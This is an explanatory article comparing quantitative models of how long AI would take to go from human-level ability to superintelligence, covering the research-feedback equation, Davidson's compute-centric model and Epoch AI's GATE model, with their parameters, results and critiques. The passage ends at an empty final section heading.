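# How long from AGI to superintelligence: quantitative models compared

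## What is being timed, and the growth equation most of the models share

Takeoff models estimate how long AI would take to go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Their estimates range from months to decades. In AI 2027, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI with superhuman coding ability arrives in 2027 and general superintelligence in 2028. The group's later, more elaborate *AI Futures Model* (2025) produces some runs in which the transition takes months and others in which progress stalls until more computing hardware arrives. In some economists' growth models, the acceleration is spread over decades because tasks that resist automation hold back everything else.

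The estimates differ partly because of disagreement about how AI research works and partly because the models measure different intervals. One model starts when AI can do all of a company's coding, another when it can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. The end point may be superintelligence, full automation or a date at which an equation goes to infinity. Two modellers could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still publish different durations. "Takeoff duration" here means the calendar time between a model's stated start and end milestones, and a figure is of little use without both.

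Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly every cognitive task a human can. The term is too vague to date AGI's arrival, so each modeller replaces it with a narrower one. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes "far better" measurable by requiring the gap between an ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Other modellers use a different threshold or none at all.

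The reason to expect a fast transition goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage.

### Two routes to better AI

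AI improves when developers use more computing hardware or better software, which here includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Modellers often combine hardware and software into effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer with ten times as many chips, and algorithms that need a tenth of the computation for the same result, has a hundred times the effective compute, or two orders of magnitude more.

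*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a developer can use an improved system in the next round of research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, with the stock of hardware fixed. Most of the mathematics below concerns this case because it is the simplest.

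### The research equation

Economists have long modelled technological progress with an equation that makes new ideas depend on the number of researchers and on the ideas already found. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work, adjusted for skill and speed. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which software improves.

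The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because people duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, a developer needs four times the staff to double the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant staff, software improves by the same percentage every year if β is 0, and by the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage, if β is 1.

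Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. Better software raises the denominator, A^β, so the growth rate falls unless the workforce keeps expanding. For growth to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort goes with λ/β doublings of software. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes r in almost the same way, as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles.

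Full automation of AI R&D (the research and engineering that produces better AI systems) changes where E comes from. Chan and colleagues give the following derivation.

1. Once AI does all the research, E is the number of AI researchers that the available hardware can run, adjusted for how good each one is.
2. Suppose that every software improvement makes AI cheaper to run. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles as well.
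3. Suppose instead that every improvement makes training more efficient, so that a fixed stock of hardware yields a more capable system. The number of AI researchers stays the same but each one gets more done. If the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to that gain, E again doubles when A doubles.
4. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the hardware.
5. Putting kA in place of E gives dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
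6. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k^λ × A^(λ−β).

The right-hand side of the last line no longer depends on human hiring. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement in software raises its growth rate. If the two are equal, software grows exponentially. If λ is smaller than β, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

The weakest assumption is probably that A is proportional to E (step 3), which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. It could be wrong in either direction. A very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case gains in capability add more to research effort than the equation allows. In the other direction, the equation has no term for the computation that researchers need to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips for experiments might spend much of their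 time waiting, and several of the models add a term for this. Economists have also tested equations of this kind mostly against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

Ord raises a different objection. If A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same ability, and does not model gains in intelligence. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since a developer could put some of the effort into smarter systems instead.

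Acceleration is easier to reach if hardware can improve too. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds two hardware loops to the software one: AI designing better chips, and AI and robots building more chips. When several loops run together, their r values add up, and progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. Leaving aside any human effort to slow things down, the note puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone and about 90% for all three loops combined, and describes these figures as rough judgements.

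### Shrinking and lengthening doublings

Forethought illustrates the feedback loop with a toy example that needs no exponents. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half, so each doubling takes longer than the last. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work required for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

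The doubling ratio, b, is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. It follows directly from the growth rate in step 6. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Chan and colleagues work through one case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.31 per doubling, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. (An average λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to square with the usual story about duplicated work and suggests caution about the estimates.)

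A small difference in b makes a large difference in time. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes four months. The ratio of 0.7 comes from the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 takeoff model, and 1.2 comes from the median case of its newer model. Both apply only loosely here, because the group measures doublings of the speed-up that AI gives to research. The 1.2 also reflects only improvements in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). The full model includes growing hardware as well, so it moves faster.

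| Doubling | b = 0.7: length (total elapsed), months | b = 1.0: length (total elapsed), months | b = 1.2: length (total elapsed), months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 (4.0) | 4.0 (4.0) | 4.0 (4.0) |
| 2nd | 2.8 (6.8) | 4.0 (8.0) | 4.8 (8.8) |
| 3rd | 2.0 (8.8) | 4.0 (12.0) | 5.8 (14.6) |
| 5th | 1.0 (11.1) | 4.0 (20.0) | 8.3 (29.8) |
| 7th | 0.5 (12.2) | 4.0 (28.0) | 11.9 (51.7) |
| 10th | 0.2 (13.0) | 4.0 (40.0) | 20.6 (103.8) |

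Ten doublings multiply software quality by 1,024, about three orders of magnitude. They take thirteen months at a ratio of 0.7, three years and four months at 1.0, and more than eight and a half years at 1.2. But after two doublings, the three cases are still within two months of each other, so an observer with noisy data would have trouble telling them apart until the fast case was nearly over.

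Progress can also be fast when the ratio is above 1. In the 1.2 column, software becomes eight times better in under fifteen months. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling after full automation takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A short takeoff can therefore depend as much on how fast AI is improving at the start of the timed period as on whether progress then accelerates.

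### Different uses of the letter r

The letter r has more than one meaning in these models. Chan and colleagues and Forethought use it for the ratio λ/β, as we do here throughout. Ord uses it for the whole exponent in step 5, 1 + λ − β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, so it is easy to miss a mix-up, but they are equal only when β is 1 or when λ equals β. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. A reader who took the 1.25 for a ratio would greatly underestimate the returns to research.

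Modellers who use the ratio may still define its input differently. Some estimate what happens when research labour doubles, others what happens when all research spending doubles, including spending on equipment. Chan and colleagues point out that the value for labour alone is lower and is the relevant one when the hardware stays fixed.

The value of r determines whether doublings shorten, but not how quickly progress accelerates, because r is the quotient λ/β and the doubling ratio depends on the difference λ − β. For example, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 give an r of about 1.39 and a doubling ratio of 0.76. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the doubling ratio is 0.82. Calculating the pace therefore requires λ and β separately, as well as the length of the first doubling.

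### Equations that reach infinity

When the doubling ratio is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. With a first doubling of four months and a ratio of 0.7, the total is 4/(1 − 0.7), or about 13.3 months. At that point the equation gives infinitely good software. This is called a singularity, and it can seem like a reason to reject any model that contains one.

Ord argues that this would be a mistake, and the table supports him. Ten doublings are complete at 13.0 months, when software is 1,024 times better than at the start. The impossible part of the curve covers only about the last eleven days. Ord compares the situation to exponential growth in an animal population, which can describe the early years very well even though overcrowding, negligible at first, later flattens the curve into an S. An accelerating curve may fit for only a short stretch of calendar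 time and still cover a very large range of ability.

Human population growth is a real-world example of the same pattern. In the rounded figures Forethought uses, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. An equation fitted to those dates would have a singularity. Growth accelerated up to the twentieth century and has since slowed.

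For AI software, r must eventually drop below 1 as progress meets computational and physical limits, and Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Delays in the research cycle could end the acceleration sooner. Whether any of this changes a takeoff duration depends on where the end milestone lies. If superintelligence is far below the limits, they barely affect its date, and the AI Futures Project finds that in its model they usually slow progress to ASI only somewhat. A time to singularity differs from a takeoff duration. In the equation, ability reaches every finite level before the singularity, so the model can hold until that date at the latest.

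### What a model produces and what its author believes

Nobody knows λ, β or the length of the first doubling precisely, so modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation. They assign each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draw a value from each, run the model, and repeat this many times to get a range of durations. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, research taste alone is enough to make successive doublings shorter in 38% of runs, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. The 1.2 in the table comes from a single run with every parameter at its median, so it doesn't show this variation.

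The spread reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller put in. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran a Monte Carlo simulation that included a range for how far software efficiency could ultimately improve. In the paper's online discussion, one of the two accepted as "totally fair" the criticism that the real uncertainty about this parameter was much larger than their range. A wider range would have put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

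Forecasters also adjust their models' results. Using his own parameters in the model, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gets a 26% chance that going from the full automation of coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. His overall estimates are 30% and 60%. He raises the three-year figure so much mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thinks could carry AI to superintelligence within three years even if software progress alone did not accelerate. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also shifts some probability towards faster takeoffs, and says he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when the first milestones will arrive.

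## Davidson's compute-centric model: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

The research equation is simplest once AI does all of its own research. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts at an earlier point, when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. His median estimate is that it would take about three years to get from there to AI that can do all of them.

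Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute a developer needs to train the second AI rather than the first. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, which he calculates with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The approach is compute-centric because it assumes that some amount of computation, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. Epoch AI's later GATE model uses the same approach.

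### What the percentages measure

Davidson weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. His full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair.

AI can "readily automate" a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year, whether or not they do, and if there is enough hardware to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson calls a takeoff measured this way a capabilities takeoff, as opposed to an impact takeoff, which is measured by what AI actually changes in the world. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, provided that AGI does what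 its developers intend.

Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is "fairly arbitrary". AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. About half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour, so at 20% AI could add roughly a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year, to world output.

A historical comparison in Davidson's companion post casts doubt on the 20% starting point. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and machines may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks they did, using methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. If AI reached 20% in a similar way, the milestone might come decades before AGI and feel like ordinary progress.

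### The size of the gap

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), and that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32. The gap is 4 orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from about 1 to 8 plausible.

The evidence in the Open Philanthropy report is indirect. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, a factor of 90,000, or about 5 OOMs. He also expects larger language models to solve some benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and tasks in the economy vary more than benchmarks. If some work requires training on problems that take months of thought, the gap could exceed 5 OOMs.

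Comparisons between brains give smaller estimates of the gap. Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" in his own word, to 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger. An AI model ten times larger might need a hundred times the training computation, which suggests a gap of about 2 OOMs. The difficulty of automating only part of a job also suggests a narrower gap. Tasks within a job depend on one another, so an AI that could take over a fifth of them without much reorganisation might be nearly able to do them all.

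In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers objects that much of this evidence doesn't measure the gap between the valuable tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. AI can be far ahead of humans at one task and far behind at another, and comparing brain sizes misses this because it puts all ability on a single scale. At most, such a comparison gives a lower bound on the gap. The largest lower bound is the one that matters, and averaging several underestimates the gap. The reviewer suspects that the gap could be more than 8 OOMs if the hardest valuable tasks need a kind of training that takes more compute.

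The point about lower bounds seems right and should raise the best guess, but probably not far beyond Davidson's range. He also has an upper bound. If 10^36 FLOP is enough for AGI and 10^27 is too little for AI that does 20% of tasks, the gap is under 9 OOMs. His argument about partial automation, which isn't a lower bound either, still lowers the estimate. If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap means useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research, so takeoff lasts longer but AGI comes sooner.

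### One simulated year

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent. At each step, the simulation uses the current effective compute to determine which tasks AI can do, then calculates how much each of the three factors grows. A rough hand calculation with Davidson's inputs illustrates this for a year near the start of takeoff.

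1. AI can do 20% of tasks in the general economy. AI research is probably easier to automate, so suppose AI can already do 40% of the tasks there. Davidson estimates that this makes research go about 1.8 times as fast.
2. Growing human effort alone would double software quality every 2.2 years or so. At 1.8 times that pace, software improves by a factor of about 1.75 in the year.
3. Computation per dollar would otherwise double about every three years. With the same speed-up it rises by a factor of about 1.5.
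4. World spending on AI computation also doubles about every three years, and the largest training run roughly doubles its share of the world's chips. Together these multiply spending on the run by about 2.5.
5. The product is about 6.6, or 0.8 OOMs. AI has crossed a fifth of a 4-OOM gap.
6. If tasks were spread evenly along the gap, AI could now do about 36% of them. It can also do more of the research, so the next year starts with a larger speed-up.

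The speed-up grows steeply as automation approaches 100%. When AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and double their output on each remaining task, so total output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, but the human half then limits total output. Davidson sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.67, which caps the gain from automating half of tasks at a factor of eight, however much AI labour is available. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3. For 20% the range is 1.25 to 1.95, and for 75% it is 4 to 64. Davidson describes the evidence on how strong these bottlenecks are as only weakly relevant.

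The training run's share of chips can't keep rising for long. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute without help from AI grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 once the share stops rising.

### Three years and the spread around it

That simplest calculation gives a takeoff of about eight years for a 4-OOM gap. In the full simulation, with every input at Davidson's best guess, bottlenecks lengthen the takeoff to twelve years, and automation then shortens it to five.

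The three-year figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work lowered the median takeoff to three years.

Combining the two best-known numbers, four OOMs and three years, is therefore slightly misleading. Together they give 1.3 OOMs a year, or roughly 22-fold annual growth. But the run with a 4-OOM gap takes five years, at 0.8 OOMs a year (about sixfold annual growth), and the Monte Carlo medians imply about 1.1 OOMs a year (fourteenfold). Davidson puts growth over the preceding decade at about 1 OOM a year, half of it from higher spending, in the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about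 AI takeoff speeds?* So on average, effective compute grows about as fast during takeoff as before it, because AI's contribution to research largely makes up for the slowdown in spending.

The average hides a sharp acceleration, as the median doubling times from the Monte Carlo simulation show:

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Software doubles every | Computation per dollar doubles every | World output doubles every |
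|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Five years before AI can perform 100% of cognitive tasks, better software and cheaper computation together add about 0.2 OOMs a year, rising to about 2.5 one year before. Davidson uses this table in his slides to answer the objection that 20% is an arbitrary starting point. It is a good answer because readers can choose their own starting point. The world output column is less reliable because the model assumes that organisations adopt AI without delay, which Davidson accepts makes economic growth too fast.

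Estimates of the time from 20% to 100% vary widely. The next table gives them in years, assuming that AI reaches 100% by 2100. Davidson's own estimates adjust the simulation's results for what it omits.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Davidson's estimate, whole economy | Simulation, AI research | Davidson's estimate, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
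| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

In the companion post, he rounds his estimates for the whole economy to about 10% for a takeoff of under three months, 25% for under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. He calls the three-month figure especially fragile. He added about 10 percentage points to the simulation's probability of a takeoff under a year, mostly because a sudden jump in ability could cross even a wide gap. He also lengthened the simulation's takeoff times by about 30% to allow for slow adoption and the time needed to gather training data.

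The two simulation columns come from the same runs. Takeoff is longer when measured only on software and hardware research tasks, because AI reaches 20% of those tasks earlier, when progress is still slow. This change in measurement alone lengthens the median by almost half.

Board games give another reason to expect a slower takeoff. AI took decades to pass through the human range in chess, Go and checkers, so a model in which it does so across most valuable work in under ten years is somewhat suspect. Davidson replies that those decades include progress through amateur levels, while his question is about people who do a task for a living. Investment in game-playing AI also grew more slowly, and the programs didn't speed up research on their successors. These distinctions are reasonable, but he still calls the problem very important and says it needs further study.

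### What newer data change

The model's inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that software for training AGI was doubling in quality every 2.5 years, a deliberately cautious choice, since most measurements gave one to two years. He expected the big surge in AI investment around 2034, which the blog Astral Codex Ten considered much too late in its review of the model.

Davidson's Monte Carlo median for full automation was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's original date for AGI with his settings was 2040. The project reports that newer data move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computation and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected.

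That changes the date, but it should also shorten the takeoff, because faster growth in effective compute crosses the same gap in less time. Davidson also ran the simulation with a median AGI requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median date moved almost ten years earlier, from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. For AI research tasks alone, the median takeoff fell only from 4.3 years to 3.7.

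However, many of Davidson's shortest takeoffs depend on developers quickly devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. In 2023 he thought that share could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and he expected the room for growth to fall to 1 or 2 by 2030. The more the share grows before takeoff, the less its growth can speed up the crossing.

### From AGI to superintelligence

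The three years end when AI can do everything a human professional can. Davidson separately estimates the time from then until AI "very significantly surpasses" humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. His best guess is less than a year, unless people choose to go slower.

The argument rests mainly on the number of AI researchers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running one, so a developer that can train AGI can also run a great many copies. Astral Codex Ten quotes a worked example from Davidson:

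1. If 20,000 good researchers double software quality every two years, a doubling costs 40,000 researcher-years.
2. Suppose ideas are much harder to find by the time AGI arrives, and a doubling costs a hundred times as much, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. Suppose the developer trained AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, and then gives a tenth of that hardware to AGIs that each need 10^16 FLOP per second. It can run about 100 million of them.
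4. If each does as much work in a day as a human researcher, they provide 4 million researcher-years in about two weeks. Davidson allows a month.

Better software then makes the AI workforce even more productive. Davidson estimates a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate for a time on roughly fixed hardware. His estimate of returns to research, 1.25, is high enough for that, but it covers all research spending, not just labour. He also expects the supply of computing power to be growing fast by then, because AI will have been helping to design and make chips for years.

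Step 4 assumes that research divides perfectly among any number of workers (λ = 1). If the 4 million researcher-years represent 2 million people working for two years, the AGIs outnumber them 50 to 1. But with λ = 0.5, the AGIs work only about seven times as fast as those people, so the first doubling takes nearly three and a half months. A year at that pace makes software about eleven times better, which may or may not be enough for superintelligence.

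The Full Takeoff Model is more careful than this example. It includes a penalty for dividing up research and a limit from the compute needed for experiments, and software still improves almost vertically as AGI approaches in the best-guess run. But its scale of ability stops at 100% of human tasks. The simulation supports very fast growth in effective compute around AGI, while the step from AGI to superintelligence is a plausible judgement by Davidson. If superintelligence were another 4 OOMs away, getting there would take about nineteen months at the median growth rates for software and hardware one year before full automation, and growth would still be accelerating.

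Training time could slow this down considerably, but the model leaves it out. If each new system takes four months to train, as in the example, a developer can train only three in succession in a year. The reviewer points out that runaway growth requires the delay between a discovery and its use to shrink towards zero, and wants Davidson either to defend that assumption or to model the delays. Davidson acknowledges that long training runs and expensive experiments could become bottlenecks, but still expects superintelligence within a year.

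Astral Codex Ten found that most changes to the inputs of Davidson's model only shifted the date of the explosion, but that the model's "conservative" preset removed the explosion.

The argument is also weaker if AGI takes less compute to train. If training required 10^28 FLOP and the rest of the example stayed the same, the developer could run only about 10,000 AGIs, half the number of human researchers in step 1. Davidson accepts that if the requirement is below this level, there may be too few AGIs to speed up research much. Evidence that AGI needs less compute than he assumed therefore suggests that AGI will arrive sooner, but it also undercuts his main reason for expecting superintelligence within a year of AGI.

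## Epoch AI's GATE model: growth and capability after full automation

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the world economy and produces growth rates for the years before and after full automation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released the model in March 2025, and *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) gives its equations. Davidson's scale of ability stops at 100% of cognitive tasks, and GATE's also stops at 100%. GATE keeps running after AI reaches that point, but it can't produce a time from AGI to superintelligence because it has no measure of ability above the human level.

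### How investment becomes automation

GATE is a loop. Investment in chips and algorithms raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. The effective compute available in a year is:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year. S is the efficiency of AI software, which the model sets to 1 at the start of 2025. Spending on research raises S:

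growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ) × Λ

I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant chosen to match current progress. The exponents λ and φ play the same roles as λ and β in the research equation. Λ is the fraction of the distance to the software limit that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. By default the limit is 10,000 times the 2025 level, so after a hundredfold improvement Λ is one half and software improves half as fast as it otherwise would. An equation of the same form describes the computation that a dollar of hardware buys, which can rise by up to five orders of magnitude.

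Unlike the research equation, GATE measures research effort in money, so better AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, not by adding researchers directly. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 140 times the spending, or roughly $700 billion a year instead of $5 billion. Quadrupling it would take about $100 trillion a year, close to today's entire world output, even before ideas get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that spending becomes a better measure of research as human labour matters less.

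GATE does not model AI systems that do research, so its figures for returns to research do not show whether such systems could keep accelerating progress on fixed hardware. The figures also differ between sources. Epoch AI's documentation for the model puts λ/φ at 1.25 for software, above the threshold for acceleration, while the exponents in the paper, 0.14 and 0.32, give only 0.44. The ratios seem to differ because the paper lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 to reflect that each extra dollar buys less research labour, but calculates φ from the original 0.4.

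Chips are the other part of effective compute. About 30% of the stock wears out each year, and buying replacements quickly is expensive because factories and their suppliers take time to expand. If g is the amount of computing capacity added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, the average price is this multiple of the normal one:

((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / 8g

Expanding the stock of computing hardware by half in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price per unit, doubling it costs 10 times, and tripling it costs 39 times. Erdil and colleagues base the coefficient of 2 on the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory. They use an exponent of 4 because they judge computing hardware harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which they use an exponent of 2.

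The largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Extra computation while the AI is working can make up for some missing training. By default, up to five orders of magnitude more of it counts as 2.5 more orders of magnitude of training. If X is the size of the largest run after this adjustment, then:

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ X − 30.6) / 5.9

The formula applies between 10^30.6 and 10^36.5 FLOP. The share is 10% below that range and 100% above it. The width of the range, 5.9 orders of magnitude, is GATE's version of Davidson's compute gap. Unlike his, it covers physical as well as cognitive work, and the model assumes AI can do physical tasks without robots.

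The last part of the loop turns computation into output. Dividing the computation assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person gives a number of "digital workers". Matching a person for a year takes 10^15 effective operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The first figure comes from software that reads printed characters, the second from estimates of the computation done by the human brain. Output is then:

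Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

L = (∫ (Hᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and A is productivity from all other technology, which stays constant. Hᵢ and Nᵢ are the human and digital workers on task i, and the integral runs over all tasks. The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, slightly below Davidson's 0.67, so the tasks people still do limit output slightly more.

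### A planner who knows the future

In GATE, a single imaginary decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, makes every choice. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise:

∫ e^(−(d − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and t is time in years. The discount rate d is 5% a year and n is population growth. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The software searches for the best plan in one-year steps over about 160 years.

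The planner has perfect foresight. It knows that AI can eventually do every task and exactly how much computation that will take, so it is willing to invest enormous sums long before AI earns anything. Real investors lack this knowledge, compete with one another, and capture only part of the benefit of their research. Epoch built optional add-ons for some of these complications.

### The default run

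With the default settings, the planner starts by spending far more on AI than the world actually does. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report simulated AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), gives 20%, or nearly $20 trillion. Actual spending on computing hardware in 2024, which is the model's starting point, was around $200 billion.

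In GATE, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Growth passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, which suggests that AI reaches that share around 2027. Growth above 30%, a common definition of "explosive" growth, requires AI to be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks.

The launch post gives looser dates for later developments. Even on conservative assumptions, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Growth during the automation period is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade. The model has no wages, prices or interest rates, because the planner assigns people to tasks without a labour market.

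As in Davidson's model, partial automation can raise output a great deal. The table shows the largest possible increase over an economy in which people do all the work, assuming unlimited digital workers and a fixed stock of ordinary capital. The figures are calculated from GATE's default equations.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Training run needed (effective FLOP) | Maximum output if people change tasks freely | Maximum output if nobody changes task |
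|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10^29.4 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 10^30.7 | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 10^32.0 | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10^33.3 | 45 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 10^34.0 | no maximum | no maximum |

By default, people in the model change tasks freely. In the alternative setting, anyone whose task AI takes over never works on another. Neither is realistic, and the truth presumably lies between them. The choice makes a large difference at 90% automation and none at 100%, when no task needs people. Erdil and colleagues report that it usually has only a modest effect on growth.

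Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell says growth this fast would require rapid gains across nearly the whole economy within two years, including among people who mine ore by hand. Potlogea and Ho agree that the figure is extremely unlikely and call the default run "far too aggressive to be plausible".

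Potlogea and Ho still think the general pattern is informative, because it survives when they turn on three add-ons together. The first cuts the effectiveness of research spending to a tenth, as a stand-in for benefits that the investor doesn't capture. The second makes investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks. The third stops people from changing tasks. With all three on, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Yet with the first two add-ons, AI investment in 2025 is still 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why this is so far above actual investment. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little, but it could equally mean that the model is wrong about something investors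 can see.

Benzell and Fradkin's more serious criticisms concern the model's structure. They see no real justification for the curve that turns computation into automated tasks, and Epoch AI itself lists that curve's two parameters among the most important in the model. They also object that the model uses a single number for how easily any task can replace any other, which makes trimming hedges and driving a bus as interchangeable as any other pair of tasks. The number's source supports this objection, because Erdil and colleagues take it from a survey of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy, not how easily one task replaces another. Potlogea and Ho reply that much stronger bottlenecks usually fail to prevent the acceleration, which helps defend the number's value but doesn't answer the objection to using only one.

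Benzell is less convincing when he says he has no idea where the initial 10% of automated tasks comes from. The paper gives two sources: the share of world output spent on computing in the 2000s and a study of how automation changed US work between 1987 and 2017. Both are imprecise but suggest a figure of about 10%.

### Growth after full automation

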